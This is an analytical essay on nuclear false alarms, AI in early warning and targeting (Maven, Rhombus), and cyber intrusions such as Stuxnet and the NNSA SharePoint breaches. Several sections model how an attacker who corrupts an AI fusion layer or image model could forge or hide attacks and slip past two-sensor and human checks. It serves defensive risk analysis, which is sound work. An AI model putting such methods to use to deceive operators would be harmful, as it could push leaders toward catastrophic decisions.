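The attack on the screens was an exercise scenario from software NORAD was testing, and the simulated data somehow reached the regular warning display. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on declassified files, calls this a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The Air Force moved such tests to a separate building at a cost of $16 million, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

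The best-known story about the alarm may come from a different date. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, told a colleague that he was woken at three in the morning with news of 250 Soviet missiles, and then of 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter, a third call reported that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The exercise tape in Brzezinski's account fits 1979, but the hour fits 1980 better, because the first false missiles that day appeared at about 2:25 a.m. in Washington.

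The alarm also frightened the Soviet leadership. Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". American journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see the American alert on their screens and raise their own alert level in response. A Pentagon official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

### The faulty chip

The failure of a chip worth less than half a dollar caused the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go. When the chip failed, it replaced some of the zeros with twos.

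*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) uses official records to reconstruct what followed. On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and another command post's display showed 9,000 for about as long. Nobody raised an alert. At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Two minutes after the first two missiles appeared, SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines.

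NORAD reported within another minute that no sensor had detected anything. The display cleared and SAC told the crews to shut down the engines but stay in the aircraft. Then SAC's display showed 2,020 land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's showed 200 from submarines. A later reading at the Pentagon showed 220 missiles as having already hit.

In their report to the Senate, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Hart and Goldwater (1980) write that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data was false. Yet the duty officer at the Pentagon still called a Threat Assessment Conference, which brings in senior commanders, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The alert lasted 33 minutes.

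Staff had reason to reject the data because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts saw different numbers.

The first of these checks was possible because the satellites, and the radars that looked for submarine-launched missiles, sent their data directly to all four main command posts, including NORAD. Officers at SAC could compare NORAD's summary with the original readings. Data from the radars that looked for land-based missiles went only to NORAD, so for those missiles the other posts had to rely on NORAD's analysis and on the satellites.

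NORAD itself could not see the false numbers because it had no display of what it was sending. Engineers later added a display and software to check each outgoing message against the data it was based on. They also changed the test messages so they no longer looked like warnings.

On 6 June, NORAD ran the computers in the same arrangement to find the fault. False missiles appeared again, and SAC again started its bombers' engines. NORAD formally declared the alarm false after three and a half minutes, but SAC ended its alert only 17 minutes after the first reading.

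Accounts differ on how dangerous this was. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly and prevented any irrevocable step. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both descriptions seem fair. Starting an engine is reversible, but the alert happened in peacetime, and officers might have been slower to dismiss it during a crisis.

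### Sunlight over Montana

The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 began in a satellite sensor. Soviet satellites detected missile launches by the infrared light from rocket exhaust, and they viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle to reduce the sunlight reaching them from the ground. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, calculated that the sun, a missile base in Montana and the satellite on watch were in line at the time of the alarm. High clouds above the base could have reflected sunlight towards the satellite. This is their best guess, because nobody recorded the clouds for that purpose.

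Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker outside Moscow that had to validate the satellites' warnings. The system reported one launch, then four more. Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles and reported a false alarm. He also distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing, according to Physics Today.

Forden and colleagues do not give the length of the alarm. Soviet radars detected missiles much later than the satellites did, so an officer who waited for radar to confirm a launch could use up half of the roughly 30 minutes available.

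Several higher command centres would also have assessed the alarm, and at least one might have recognised it as false, so Petrov's decision did not necessarily prevent a war, although popular accounts say it did. The Soviet Union later added a satellite that watched the same missile fields from a different angle, so that sunlight could not blind both satellites at once.

### Why two sensors must agree

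American warning officers rely on dual phenomenology, the use of two different kinds of sensor to check for an attack. Satellites detect the heat of rocket motors, and radars track objects in flight. Sunlight reflected off a cloud can set off a satellite's infrared sensor, but a radar would not register the cloud as a warhead. A satellite would not have detected hundreds of rocket motors when the rising moon triggered a false alarm at the Greenland radar in 1960.

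The system needs this check because it produces many doubtful signals. According to Hart and Goldwater, officers held 1,544 routine conferences in 1979 to discuss sensor readings and equipment changes, and 78 more about launches that might have threatened North America. NORAD estimated that computers or communications equipment produced a false message two or three times a year.

A simple calculation shows how much a second sensor helps. The numbers are invented, and the real ones are secret. Suppose that the chance of an attack in any given alert window, a short period in which officers may have to act, is 1 in 100,000. Each sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of windows without one. The chance of an attack, once the alarms have sounded, is:

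chance of attack = (a × d) / (a × d + (1 − a) × f)

Here a is the probability of an attack before any alarm, and the probability of seeing these alarms is d if there is an attack and f if there is none.

In 100 million windows there would be 1,000 attacks. One sensor would detect 990 of them and give false alarms in about 100,000 other windows. So the chance that a single alarm means an attack is under way is 990 in about 101,000, or roughly 1 per cent.

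Two sensors would both detect about 980 of the attacks. If their errors are independent, they would both give a false alarm in only 1 window in a million, or 100 times in all. When both sensors give an alarm, the probability of a real attack is therefore 980 in 1,080, or about 91 per cent.

Suppose both readings pass through a fusion layer, the software that combines them, and an attacker has compromised it so that it forges both alarms in 1 window in 2,000. That adds 50,000 false double alarms to the 100 that would have happened anyway, so the chance that a double alarm is real falls to about 980 in 51,000, or 2 per cent. Operators who don't know about the intrusion will still put it at 91 per cent.

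The second alarm has lost nearly all its value because it no longer comes from an independent source, even though the sensors are no worse than before.

The figure of one in 2,000 is better understood as the chance that the attacker has chosen this particular window, for example for a single operation planned for one night. If the attacker forged alarms repeatedly at that rate, the victims would soon notice.

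### Hidden attacks and alarms that nobody believes

The same model applies to an attacker who wants to hide a real attack. In an uncompromised system, both sensors would miss an attack only 1 time in 10,000, so when both are silent, the chance that an attack is under way falls to about 1 in a billion. If a compromised fusion layer blanks the screens in half of all attacks, the chance during a silence is about 1 in 200,000. That is still small, but it is 5,000 times what the operators believe. The chance that both alarms sound in a real attack also falls from 98 to 49 per cent.

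The attacker might need to silence only one sensor. When one sensor raises an alarm and the other does not, the chance of an attack is only about 1 in 10,000 if the system is working normally. Officers would rightly dismiss nearly every such alarm, which is roughly what they did in 1979. Someone who silenced one sensor during a real attack would exploit that habit. The two-sensor rule protects strongly against forged attacks but makes it easier to hide a real one.

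| What the operators see | Chance of attack, sound system | Chance of attack, compromised fusion layer |
|---|---|---|
| Two alarms | 91% | 2%, if it forges both in 1 window in 2,000 |
| No alarms | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 200,000, if it hides half of all attacks |
| One alarm, one silent sensor | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200, if it silences that sensor in half of all attacks |
| Two alarms in a crisis | 99.9% | 66%, if it forges both in 1 window in 2,000 |

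The last row is for a hypothetical crisis that has raised the chance of an attack, before any alarm, to 1 in 1,000. A single alarm would then mean about an even chance that an attack was under way. An attacker who wanted to start a war would therefore wait for a crisis, when officers already think an attack is more likely.

A true alarm can also fail because operators don't trust it. Suppose they think there is 1 chance in 100 that someone has compromised the fusion layer in the way described. Two alarms should then make them only about 62 per cent confident that an attack is under way. If they think there is 1 chance in 10, the figure falls to 16 per cent. A rumour of an intrusion would be enough to cause this doubt, even if the system were working perfectly and the attack were real.

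In 1980, Hart and Goldwater noted "an air of confusion" after the officers realised that the data was wrong, and asked whether the officers could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of false data. An attacker could produce such a burst deliberately, in the hope that officers would dismiss the next alarm as false too.

### A few minutes and a screen

Checking the warnings against other sensors worked in 1979 and 1980, but it took up much of the time available. Brzezinski understood that a president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. The 1979 alarm lasted about six minutes before satellite data showed it was false. On 3 June 1980, NORAD gave its first informal answer after about three minutes, but its formal answer came 29 minutes after the first false reading. A land-based missile from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and one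 from a submarine near the coast would have taken much less.

AI could save some of this time by combining data faster. Mike Brown, then director of the Defense Innovation Unit, said Pathfinder cut minutes from a decision that NORAD has about 12 minutes to make. That helps if the officers use the saved minutes to call a radar station and ask what its operators can see. If their superiors expect an answer sooner instead, the officers may have less time for this check, which exposed each of these errors.

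People also tend to defer to a display. The 2023 reconstruction highlights how much weight officers in 1980 gave to random numbers from NORAD while the direct sensor displays in front of them showed no attack. SAC started its engines again on 6 June, when NORAD was already looking for a known fault.

But the deference was only partly psychological, because SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bombers on any sign of attack. After June 1980, the officer had orders, in most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with readings direct from the sensors before alerting the bombers. This change made the human in the loop a much better safeguard against false alarms.

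A learned model could make false alarms harder to resolve. During the 1980 false alarms, SAC resolved its doubts by telephoning NORAD. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* points out that such a call may not help if NORAD's staff don't know how the model produced its picture. A confidence score such as "94 per cent" could make this worse, because it looks like a measurement even when somebody has corrupted the model. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, also worry that AI could overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis and amplify their blind spots.

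A deliberate forgery would look different from the faults of 1980. The faulty chip produced random numbers that differed between command posts. An attacker inside the fusion layer could send every post the same plausible attack, with submarine missiles arriving first and land-based missiles later. That would remove two of the three reasons staff had in 1980 for rejecting the false data. The third reason was that the direct sensor displays showed no missiles, which staff could check only if they still had those displays. An attacker who knew that Petrov had doubted a warning of only five missiles would also forge a larger number.

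### Could AI make false alarms rarer?

Critics sometimes underrate the case for AI in early warning. Agahi argues that it could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of earlier ones, combine the result with other data and recognise when a faulty sensor has caused a warning. The American satellites already compared signatures in 1980, but a learned model might use many more features of the signal than a programmer could write rules for.

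Training data is also easier to find for recognising false alarms than for recognising an attack, because warning centres have decades of records of reflections, forest fires, satellite re-entries and test launches. Forden and colleagues point out that by 2000 the Russians had an enviable database of such natural phenomena. A model can learn from these real examples what a false alarm looks like, but it may also learn to dismiss a real attack.

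It is less clear that AI would have prevented the historical alarms. Careful engineering dealt with two of them, through a separate test computer after the 1979 alarm and ordinary error-checking after the 1980 one. AI might have helped in 1983, but the satellites had only just entered service, so a model would probably have had no example of that alignment of sun and clouds to learn from.

The calculation can help judge the trade. If AI cut each sensor's false alarms from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent of windows, the gains would be large. One alarm would mean about a 9 per cent chance of attack instead of 1 per cent, and two would mean 99.9 per cent instead of 91. Officers would also face far fewer false alarms from single sensors, which might keep them more alert.

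However, if the AI sits in a compromised fusion layer that forges both alarms in 1 window in 2,000, two alarms still mean only a 2 per cent chance that the warning is real. The operators are now worse off in one respect, because they believe the chance is 99.9 per cent. In 100 million windows, the better sensors would remove 99 of the 100 accidental double alarms, while the compromised layer would add 50,000. For the change to reduce false double alarms, the new software must cause them in fewer than about one in a million windows, counting both cyberattacks and its own faults. Testing could not easily demonstrate such a low rate.

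This is an argument about where in the warning system to put AI. A model that cleans up the signal from one satellite can reduce that satellite's false alarms, and an attacker who corrupts the model still has to spoof the radar. A warning centre could use AI in this way, and even show officers a picture that combines data from several sensors, provided that it also kept the direct feed from each sensor and required someone to check those feeds before any aircrew started its engines.

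## Maven, Rhombus and AI used to find targets

Nuclear targeting means finding an opponent's missiles, submarines and command posts, following the ones that move, keeping strike plans current and working out afterwards what a strike destroyed. Unlike early warning, which deals with missiles already launched, it deals mostly with those still on the ground or under the sea.

The American armed forces have used Maven, which analyses imagery and other intelligence, to help find thousands of conventional targets. Rhombus Power, a California company, sells prediction software to the US Air Force. Neither Maven nor Rhombus's software has a publicly documented role in planning nuclear strikes.

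### From a target list to a strike plan

According to Saltini and colleagues, staff keep a database of possible targets, with the location of each and the intelligence about it. Missile silos are easy to track because they never move, but analysts have to find a mobile launcher or a submarine again each time it moves. To do this, they merge new satellite images and other sensor data with older records. Software can then rank the targets by the threat they pose, their importance and their current position.

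Targeting officers review the ranking and the data behind it, and can override the ranking. When a commander approves a change, communications networks carry it to the forces, including ships and submarines at sea. After a strike, satellites and aircraft photograph the damage, other sensors look for signs of a detonation, and analysts update the list.

Saltini and colleagues expect AI to propose changes to the ranking and perhaps to prepare the technical data for firing. However, they acknowledge that much of the system is classified and that they have "connected the dots". For example, the manufacturer of a new Navy data link for sharing surveillance data does not mention AI, but they predict that the next version will probably include it, partly because of hints in official documents.

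There is slightly better evidence that the United States has worked on AI to watch other countries' missiles. Best Practice AI's *Pentagon research project to build threat warning system* summarises an older Reuters report in which American officials described several classified programmes meant to scan satellite images and other data for signs that North Korea was preparing a launch. In December 2025 the DAF-MIT AI Accelerator (2025), a joint office of the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, announced a machine-learning program for analysing data in the Air Force's nuclear surveillance mission. A planner could use such surveillance to choose targets, but neither source reports that anyone does.

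### Maven in the war with Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017. Its main product today is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops. The system combines drone video, satellite images, intelligence reports, maps and supply records in one display. Image-recognition models mark objects in the video and images. Users can identify a target, compare ways of attacking it and follow the outcome without switching programs, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*.

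Maven has spread quickly. A 2024 contract was meant to bring it to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations, Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000 users, twice as many as in January, Harper (2026) reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

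Much of that growth came during the American campaign against Iran in 2026. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that, according to officials, American forces used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, later said that Maven had helped them strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about one every four minutes. Many teams worked in parallel, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent checking each target.

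These totals also don't show how many of the targets were correct. Live Trading News' *Hegseth's AutoWarCom*, which credits Bloomberg, reports that the software supplied an out-of-date record for a strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab. This is a second-hand account on a financial news site, so it warrants some caution. If it is accurate, old data was enough to cause the error without a cyberattack.

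The evidence linking Maven to nuclear weapons is circumstantial. At the conference Harper covered, a senior Pentagon official said the department was extending Maven to "all the commands", which include Strategic Command. The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons* reports that a Marine Corps message describes the system as integrating "strategic, operational, and tactical data", but "strategic" there refers to a level of military planning, not to nuclear weapons.

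The Vanguard USA also cites an anonymous source who says Marines will have access to the top-secret version of Maven, but the most sensitive information about nuclear command is more tightly restricted than top-secret information generally is. Some of Strategic Command's staff probably use Maven for something, but no published source appears to show that it holds nuclear target lists or helps to write nuclear strike plans.

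### What Rhombus says it does and what the Air Force bought

Rhombus makes bolder claims about nuclear weapons. According to Fortune (2024), the company says it forecast Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead with 80 per cent certainty, and alerts government customers, whom it won't name, to imminent North Korean missile launches. Michèle Flournoy, a former Obama administration official who advises the company, said in 2023 that it was helping to warn American authorities about movements of nuclear weapons. Company officials also told Politico that they had helped to calm a confrontation between India and Pakistan. According to The New Republic, they had identified activity at Pakistani bases that could have been mistaken for nuclear escalation.

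These claims all come from Rhombus or its advisers. If they are true, the company has been tracking other states' nuclear forces for its customers. None of the claims is about planning American strikes.

Public records describe more ordinary uses of Rhombus. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Quantitative Augmentation of Enterprise-Level Decision Making* states that the Pentagon adopted the platform in 2020 to improve planning and budgeting. ExecutiveGov describes the Air Force version, Rhombus Guardian, as a way to predict how an investment in one capability would affect a whole programme and its budget. The Air Force's plans and programmes office signed an agreement for it in September 2020, worth up to $200 million. The Air Force has since committed $146 million of that, according to Federal Compass' *Air Force Award*.

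The agreement was due to end on 27 September 2025. On 26 September, the Pentagon announced a contract with Rhombus worth up to $200 million, which was probably the agreement's successor. If so, the "strategic decision making" in the description that The New Republic quotes may largely mean deciding which aircraft to buy.

In November 2020 the Air Force made Rhombus one of the suppliers for its Advanced Battle Management System, a project to connect sensors and weapons. The contract has a ceiling of $950 million, but HigherGov's *FA861221D0083* lists 0 per cent of that as used, so somebody who knew only the ceiling might mistake Rhombus for a major supplier of battlefield AI.

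*How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling ‘Predictive’ AI*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, concludes that Rhombus often failed to deliver what it had advertised. The group examined emails and military assessments and spoke to former employees and officials. Staff at one or more commands believed the company was using its contacts with senior leaders to cover up product failures. A former Rhombus vice president has sued the company, alleging among other things that it mishandled classified information to exaggerate what its products could do. Rhombus says an outside law firm found no evidence to corroborate the allegations.

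### 25,000 correct predictions

The New Republic reports that a Rhombus product called Ambient made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000, or 78 per cent, were accurate. The magazine rightly remarks that this might not be high enough for starting a nuclear conflict. But the figure is hard to interpret for any purpose, because it comes without an explanation of who judged the predictions or what counted as a correct one.

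Whether 78 per cent is a good score depends mostly on how hard the questions are. Suppose that North Korea launches missiles on 20 days of a year (an invented number). Someone who predicts "no launch" every morning will be right about 95 per cent of the time without ever warning of a launch. On such questions, 78 per cent would be poor, but it would be excellent if the questions were about which base a launcher would leave and on what day.

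A product can also have a high total score and still fail on the most important questions. This one made about 88 predictions a day, and few of them can have been about nuclear weapons. If 100 were, it could have got them all wrong and still have scored 25,000, because it made 7,000 errors in all.

The count also gives every error the same weight. A wrong forecast of a border scuffle may waste an analyst's time. A false report that a missile brigade is leaving its base could put another country's forces on alert, and missing a real departure could leave them unprepared. A buyer would need separate figures for false alarms and missed events, at least for questions with serious consequences.

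Forecasts given as probabilities need a different kind of score. A common one is the Brier score, which is the average, over all forecasts, of

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. An 80 per cent forecast of an invasion that happened scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and it would have scored 0.64 if there had been no invasion. Someone who always answers "50 per cent" scores 0.25.

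The Ukraine forecast therefore looks good, but a single forecast can't show whether the company's 80 per cent is reliable. Checking that would mean collecting all its 80 per cent forecasts and seeing whether about four in five came true. At an exhibition, Rhombus offered visitors virtual-reality headsets with case studies of its predictions, according to The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Ready to Get Rich off Trump’s Defense Department*, but a company that makes 32,000 predictions a year will have some impressive ones to show even if the rest are mediocre.

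### If a false target appears

The consequences of a corrupted targeting system depend on what the attacker makes it show, such as a missile launcher in an empty field.

The country that owns the real launchers would gain, because its opponent has a limited number of weapons and might waste one on the field. Armies have long built dummy launchers for this reason. An attacker with access to the software could add false launchers at almost no cost. In nuclear planning, the extra targets might also convince the deceived country that it needs more warheads.

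False signs that an attack is being prepared are more dangerous. If the system falsely showed launchers leaving their bases during a crisis, leaders might think an attack was close and strike first. The launchers' owner would have no reason to provoke that strike, but a third party that wanted a war between the two sides might.

An attacker could also give a real place a false label. If the system showed a nuclear command post as an ordinary air-defence site, a conventional strike on it could look like the start of an attempt to destroy the victim's nuclear forces. In May 2025 India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at an air base in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Nobody has suggested that a labelling error was involved. But *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) recounts that an adviser to Pakistan's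 prime minister later said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

Human review is a fairly good check against false targets, because they have to appear on a list that an officer reviews. If the attacker changed only the label, the officer can open the photograph and see an empty field. If the attacker also changed the photograph, the officer needs another source, such as a radar image that reached the command by a separate route. Staff revising a nuclear plan in peacetime have time for these checks, but staff processing hundreds of targets a day may not.

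### If a real target disappears

A launcher's owner benefits if the system stops showing the launcher. The experiments with patterned sheets on cars tested one way to do this from outside the system, with mixed results.

The human check is much weaker in this case, because the officer reviews only the targets on the list and doesn't see launchers that the model missed. One remedy is to have people search a random sample of the images the model marked as empty. If one such image in 1,000 contains a launcher, a sample of 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), which the analyst must then recognise. This search takes a lot of the staff time that the AI was supposed to save.

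This could raise or lower the risk of war. A hidden launcher survives a first strike, so it should discourage one, but only if the opponent suspects that the launcher exists. If a country has 60 launchers and its opponent's corrupted system shows 50, all with precise locations, the opponent's planners may advise that a disarming strike would succeed. If the opponent then attacked, the country would retaliate with the ten launchers the planners had missed.

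The deceiving country would want its opponent to know that some launchers are invisible, but it can't prove this without revealing the deception. It might also have hidden the launchers to prepare a first strike of its own.

### If commanders stop trusting the picture

As in early warning, a rumour of an intrusion could be enough to make commanders doubt everything on the screen. Spreading such a rumour would benefit any country whose opponent has better surveillance, and it probably takes the fewest resources of these attacks.

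The best safeguard is a second system to compare with the first. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes Stanley as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data. This is convenient for users, but some of the old systems might have been used to check Maven's results. If they all drew on the same data, though, the loss is small.

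A government considering a nuclear first strike would need to be nearly certain where every enemy weapon was, so doubt would probably restrain it. Doubt is less clearly helpful once a war has begun. A commander who no longer trusts the exact position of a launcher may wait, or may attack the whole area where it could be with more or larger weapons. Commanders might also keep trusting the system only when its output matches their own view, as some players did in the European Leadership Network's exercises.

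### Shanahan's argument about retaliation

Shanahan argues that AI tracking can also be dangerous when it works. Mobile launchers and submarines give a country much of its confidence in its second-strike capability because they are hard to find. If an opponent's AI could reliably locate and follow them, the country would fear losing them all at once and would have more reason to use them first in a crisis. Shanahan thinks the danger grows if a state combines such tracking with automated decisions or launches.

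Governments and their advisers take seriously the possibility that AI could help find nuclear forces. According to Su and colleagues, a 2024 report from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory warned that AI and better sensors could make American missile submarines vulnerable, and recommended adding land-based missiles that move by road. Yet Chinese specialists had already worried in 2018 that American AI could track that kind of missile. A British parliamentary committee also acknowledged in 2023 that AI might threaten second-strike forces. These reports are good evidence of fear, but they don't establish that any country can continuously track another's submarines or launchers.

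The main reply to Shanahan is that decoys and deception will keep tracking uncertain, and that a disarming strike has to be almost perfect. If an attacker has the same independent chance p of finding and destroying each of n launchers, the chance of destroying all of them is:

chance of destroying all = pⁿ

If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, the chance of destroying all of them is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent, and on average two or three survive. Even at 99 per cent for each, the chance of destroying all 50 is only about 61 per cent. If the defender adds 150 decoys that the AI can't distinguish from real launchers, the attacker has to hit 200 objects. Few leaders would accept such odds when each surviving missile could destroy a city.

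The assumption of independence matters, though, because a single form of camouflage that defeats the model may hide dozens of launchers at once. An attacker with a reliable way to recognise the launchers may likewise find them all.

This reply is convincing against the idea that AI will soon make a nuclear first strike safe, but weaker against Shanahan's argument, which is about confidence. A government can't see its rival's tracking data, so it has to guess how good the tracking is, and military planners tend to prepare for the worst. Su and colleagues write that a worried state might, for example, build more silos, make more missiles mobile or adopt a policy of launching on warning. Launching on warning would leave leaders only minutes to judge an alarm. AI tracking could therefore increase the danger even if it worked badly, as long as the other side believed it worked.

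Decoys can also cause false alarms. If a country sends dummy launchers into the countryside during a crisis to protect its real ones, the opponent's AI may report that the country is preparing to fire its missiles.

Tracking can also support what the Pentagon calls "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop a missile before it takes off, by air strike or cyber sabotage. The New Republic argues that AI could make such strikes tempting. A president given a confident prediction of a launch would be under pressure to act on it. This is another reason to want a better measure of accuracy than 78 per cent.

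### How conventional AI reaches a nuclear decision

AI outside NC3 can influence a decision about nuclear weapons through ordinary intelligence work. A president considering nuclear options will want to know what the enemy is doing, and some of that information will come from intelligence staff who also support conventional operations. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that AI in intelligence analysis and targeting could affect how leaders interpret warnings and judge an adversary's intentions, even if a human makes every decision.

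Suppose an image-recognition model misidentifies ordinary vehicles as missile launchers leaving a base. A regional headquarters includes the finding in its daily report, and an intelligence agency that uses the same model includes it in another. Both reports reach Strategic Command, where an officer sees two sources that agree. Neither report mentions the model, so the officer cannot tell that both contain the same error. An attacker could cause both false reports by corrupting the model, without accessing a nuclear network.

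Shanahan gives Maven's image recognition as an example of such an indirect influence, along with language models that staff use to analyse problems. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. This is a sensible minimum, but it would be difficult to apply fully. Terrill reports that Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day, so an analyst may write an entire assessment personally and still have read only the pages that software selected.

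AI used in conventional targeting can also affect an enemy's nuclear decisions through the targets it helps choose. Where conventional and nuclear forces share radars and communications centres, a fast bombing campaign could destroy several of these within hours, and the victim's leaders would have to decide whether the attacker was trying to disarm them. The campaign against Iran didn't test this danger, because Iran has no nuclear weapons.

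One precaution would be a list of nuclear-related sites that nobody may strike without a senior commander's approval. Staff would need to keep the list outside the targeting software and use a simple fixed rule to check every proposed target's coordinates against it. An intruder who relabelled a command post in the main database would also have to change the separate list.

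## Stuxnet and the break-ins at the US nuclear weapons agency

Hackers have got into nuclear programmes several times. They broke centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant and entered computers at the agency that makes American warheads. Published accounts of these break-ins don't mention tampering with an AI model, and nobody has publicly documented an intrusion into a system that warns of nuclear attack or carries launch orders.

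### Stuxnet

The plant at Natanz enriched uranium in thousands of centrifuges. The computers that controlled them had no connection to the internet, a precaution called an air gap. A computer worm called Stuxnet crossed the gap, probably on USB sticks or on laptops that contractors carried in. It damaged centrifuges while showing the operators falsely reassuring readings, so that they would not find the cause. The United States and Israel reportedly developed it, according to James Acton's *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020).

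The Stuxnet operation took many years of preparation and a lot of intelligence work (Lindsay, 2019, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons*). It began as reconnaissance of the network at the Natanz plant and only later interfered with valves and rotors. Security researchers identified Stuxnet in 2010 and later found a version that dated from 2007 or earlier. By 2010 it had spread to tens of thousands of computers that had nothing to do with Natanz.

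Stuxnet is good evidence that an air gap won't necessarily keep out a determined state, and that false readings can fool operators for a long time. It is weaker evidence about nuclear command. Iran had no nuclear weapons, and a centrifuge plant runs much the same way every day, which made it easier for the attackers to study. The control software followed fixed rules, so they had to understand the machinery but did not have to deceive an AI model.

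### The North Korean missile tests

In March 2017 the New York Times reported that President Obama had ordered the Pentagon three years earlier to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme, in the hope of making test launches fail. Lindsay writes more cautiously that the United States "may have" remotely manipulated data inside the missile systems.

The main evidence that it worked is the number of failures. In 2016, seven of the eight known launches of the Musudan, an intermediate-range missile, failed. Sceptics reply that new missiles often fail because of poor manufacturing or a badly adapted engine.

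The number of failed launches can't show whether sabotage was the cause. If an immature missile fails half the time, the chance of seven or more failures in eight launches is about 3.5 per cent, which would make sabotage look likely. At a failure rate of 70 per cent, the chance rises to about 26 per cent, and the failures would be unsurprising without sabotage. Outsiders don't know the true failure rate, and a single design flaw could have caused all the failures.

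In 2017 North Korea successfully tested two types of intercontinental missile. Either the sabotage did not work on the newer designs, or it had never been the main cause of the earlier failures. North Korea's engineers were presumably unsure of the cause too, since the newspaper reports had given them reason to suspect American sabotage in every ordinary fault.

### SolarWinds and SharePoint

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Energy Department, maintains the country's warheads. It oversees the weapons laboratories, whose staff now use language models, and the factories that make warhead parts.

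In 2020 investigators discovered that hackers had put malicious code into updates of SolarWinds's network-management software. Thousands of customers had installed the updates, so keeping their software up to date exposed them to this supply-chain attack. The NNSA was among the targets, and the hack affected unclassified systems, according to a person familiar with the matter cited by Fortune (2020). CPO Magazine attributes the breach to a group linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

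The Energy Department said that the malware had reached "business networks only" and had not affected the NNSA's essential national security functions. The department also disconnected the vulnerable software. *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise* quotes the statement but casts doubt on such assurances in general. Security specialists have often found that networks described as separate were connected, or that careless staff had given intruders a way between them.

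The next known breach began on 18 July 2025, when hackers attacked the department through Microsoft SharePoint, a program for sharing documents. They used a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could repair it, in the version of SharePoint that organisations run on their own servers. The department said that it mostly used Microsoft's cloud service, and that this was partly why the attack had affected only "a very small number of systems".

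Israel National News' *US nuclear security agency breached in Microsoft SharePoint hack* adds that officials "stressed that no classified data was compromised". But the department's quoted statements don't mention classified data. According to *US Nuclear Security Administration Breached in SharePoint Hack* (Apostol, 2025), the news that the NNSA was affected came from a single unnamed source who spoke to Bloomberg. The reassurance may have come from the same person. If so, it could still be true, but it would be weaker evidence than an official statement, and later articles can easily present an anonymous remark as official.

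Microsoft blamed two groups that it called Chinese nation-state actors and a third that it described only as based in China. It was still investigating whether others had used the same flaws.

### The Kansas City plant

In October 2025 the trade publication CSO reported that hackers had used SharePoint flaws to enter the NNSA's Kansas City plant, which Honeywell manages. The plant supplies about 80 per cent of the non-nuclear parts in American nuclear weapons. Federal responders had arrived there by early August, including staff of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic spying and code-breaking, according to an unnamed source cited in Slashdot's *Foreign Hackers Breached a US Nuclear Weapons Plant Via SharePoint Flaws*, which quotes the CSO report at length.

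Cybersecurity Help's *Hackers breach Kansas City nuclear weapons facility via Microsoft SharePoint flaws* dates the breach to August, but Eberly's *U.S. Nuclear Supply Chain Exposed in Cyberattack on Key Facility* dates it to July. The date affects how much blame the plant deserves, because Microsoft released its fixes on 19 July. If the hackers got in the day before, no update could have stopped them, but by August the plant would have had the fixes for nearly two weeks. Responders had arrived by early August, which makes July somewhat more likely.

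CSO's report leaves open whether the hackers were Chinese state actors or Russian criminals. Both could have used the same flaws, so Microsoft's findings about the wider campaign don't establish who hacked this plant.

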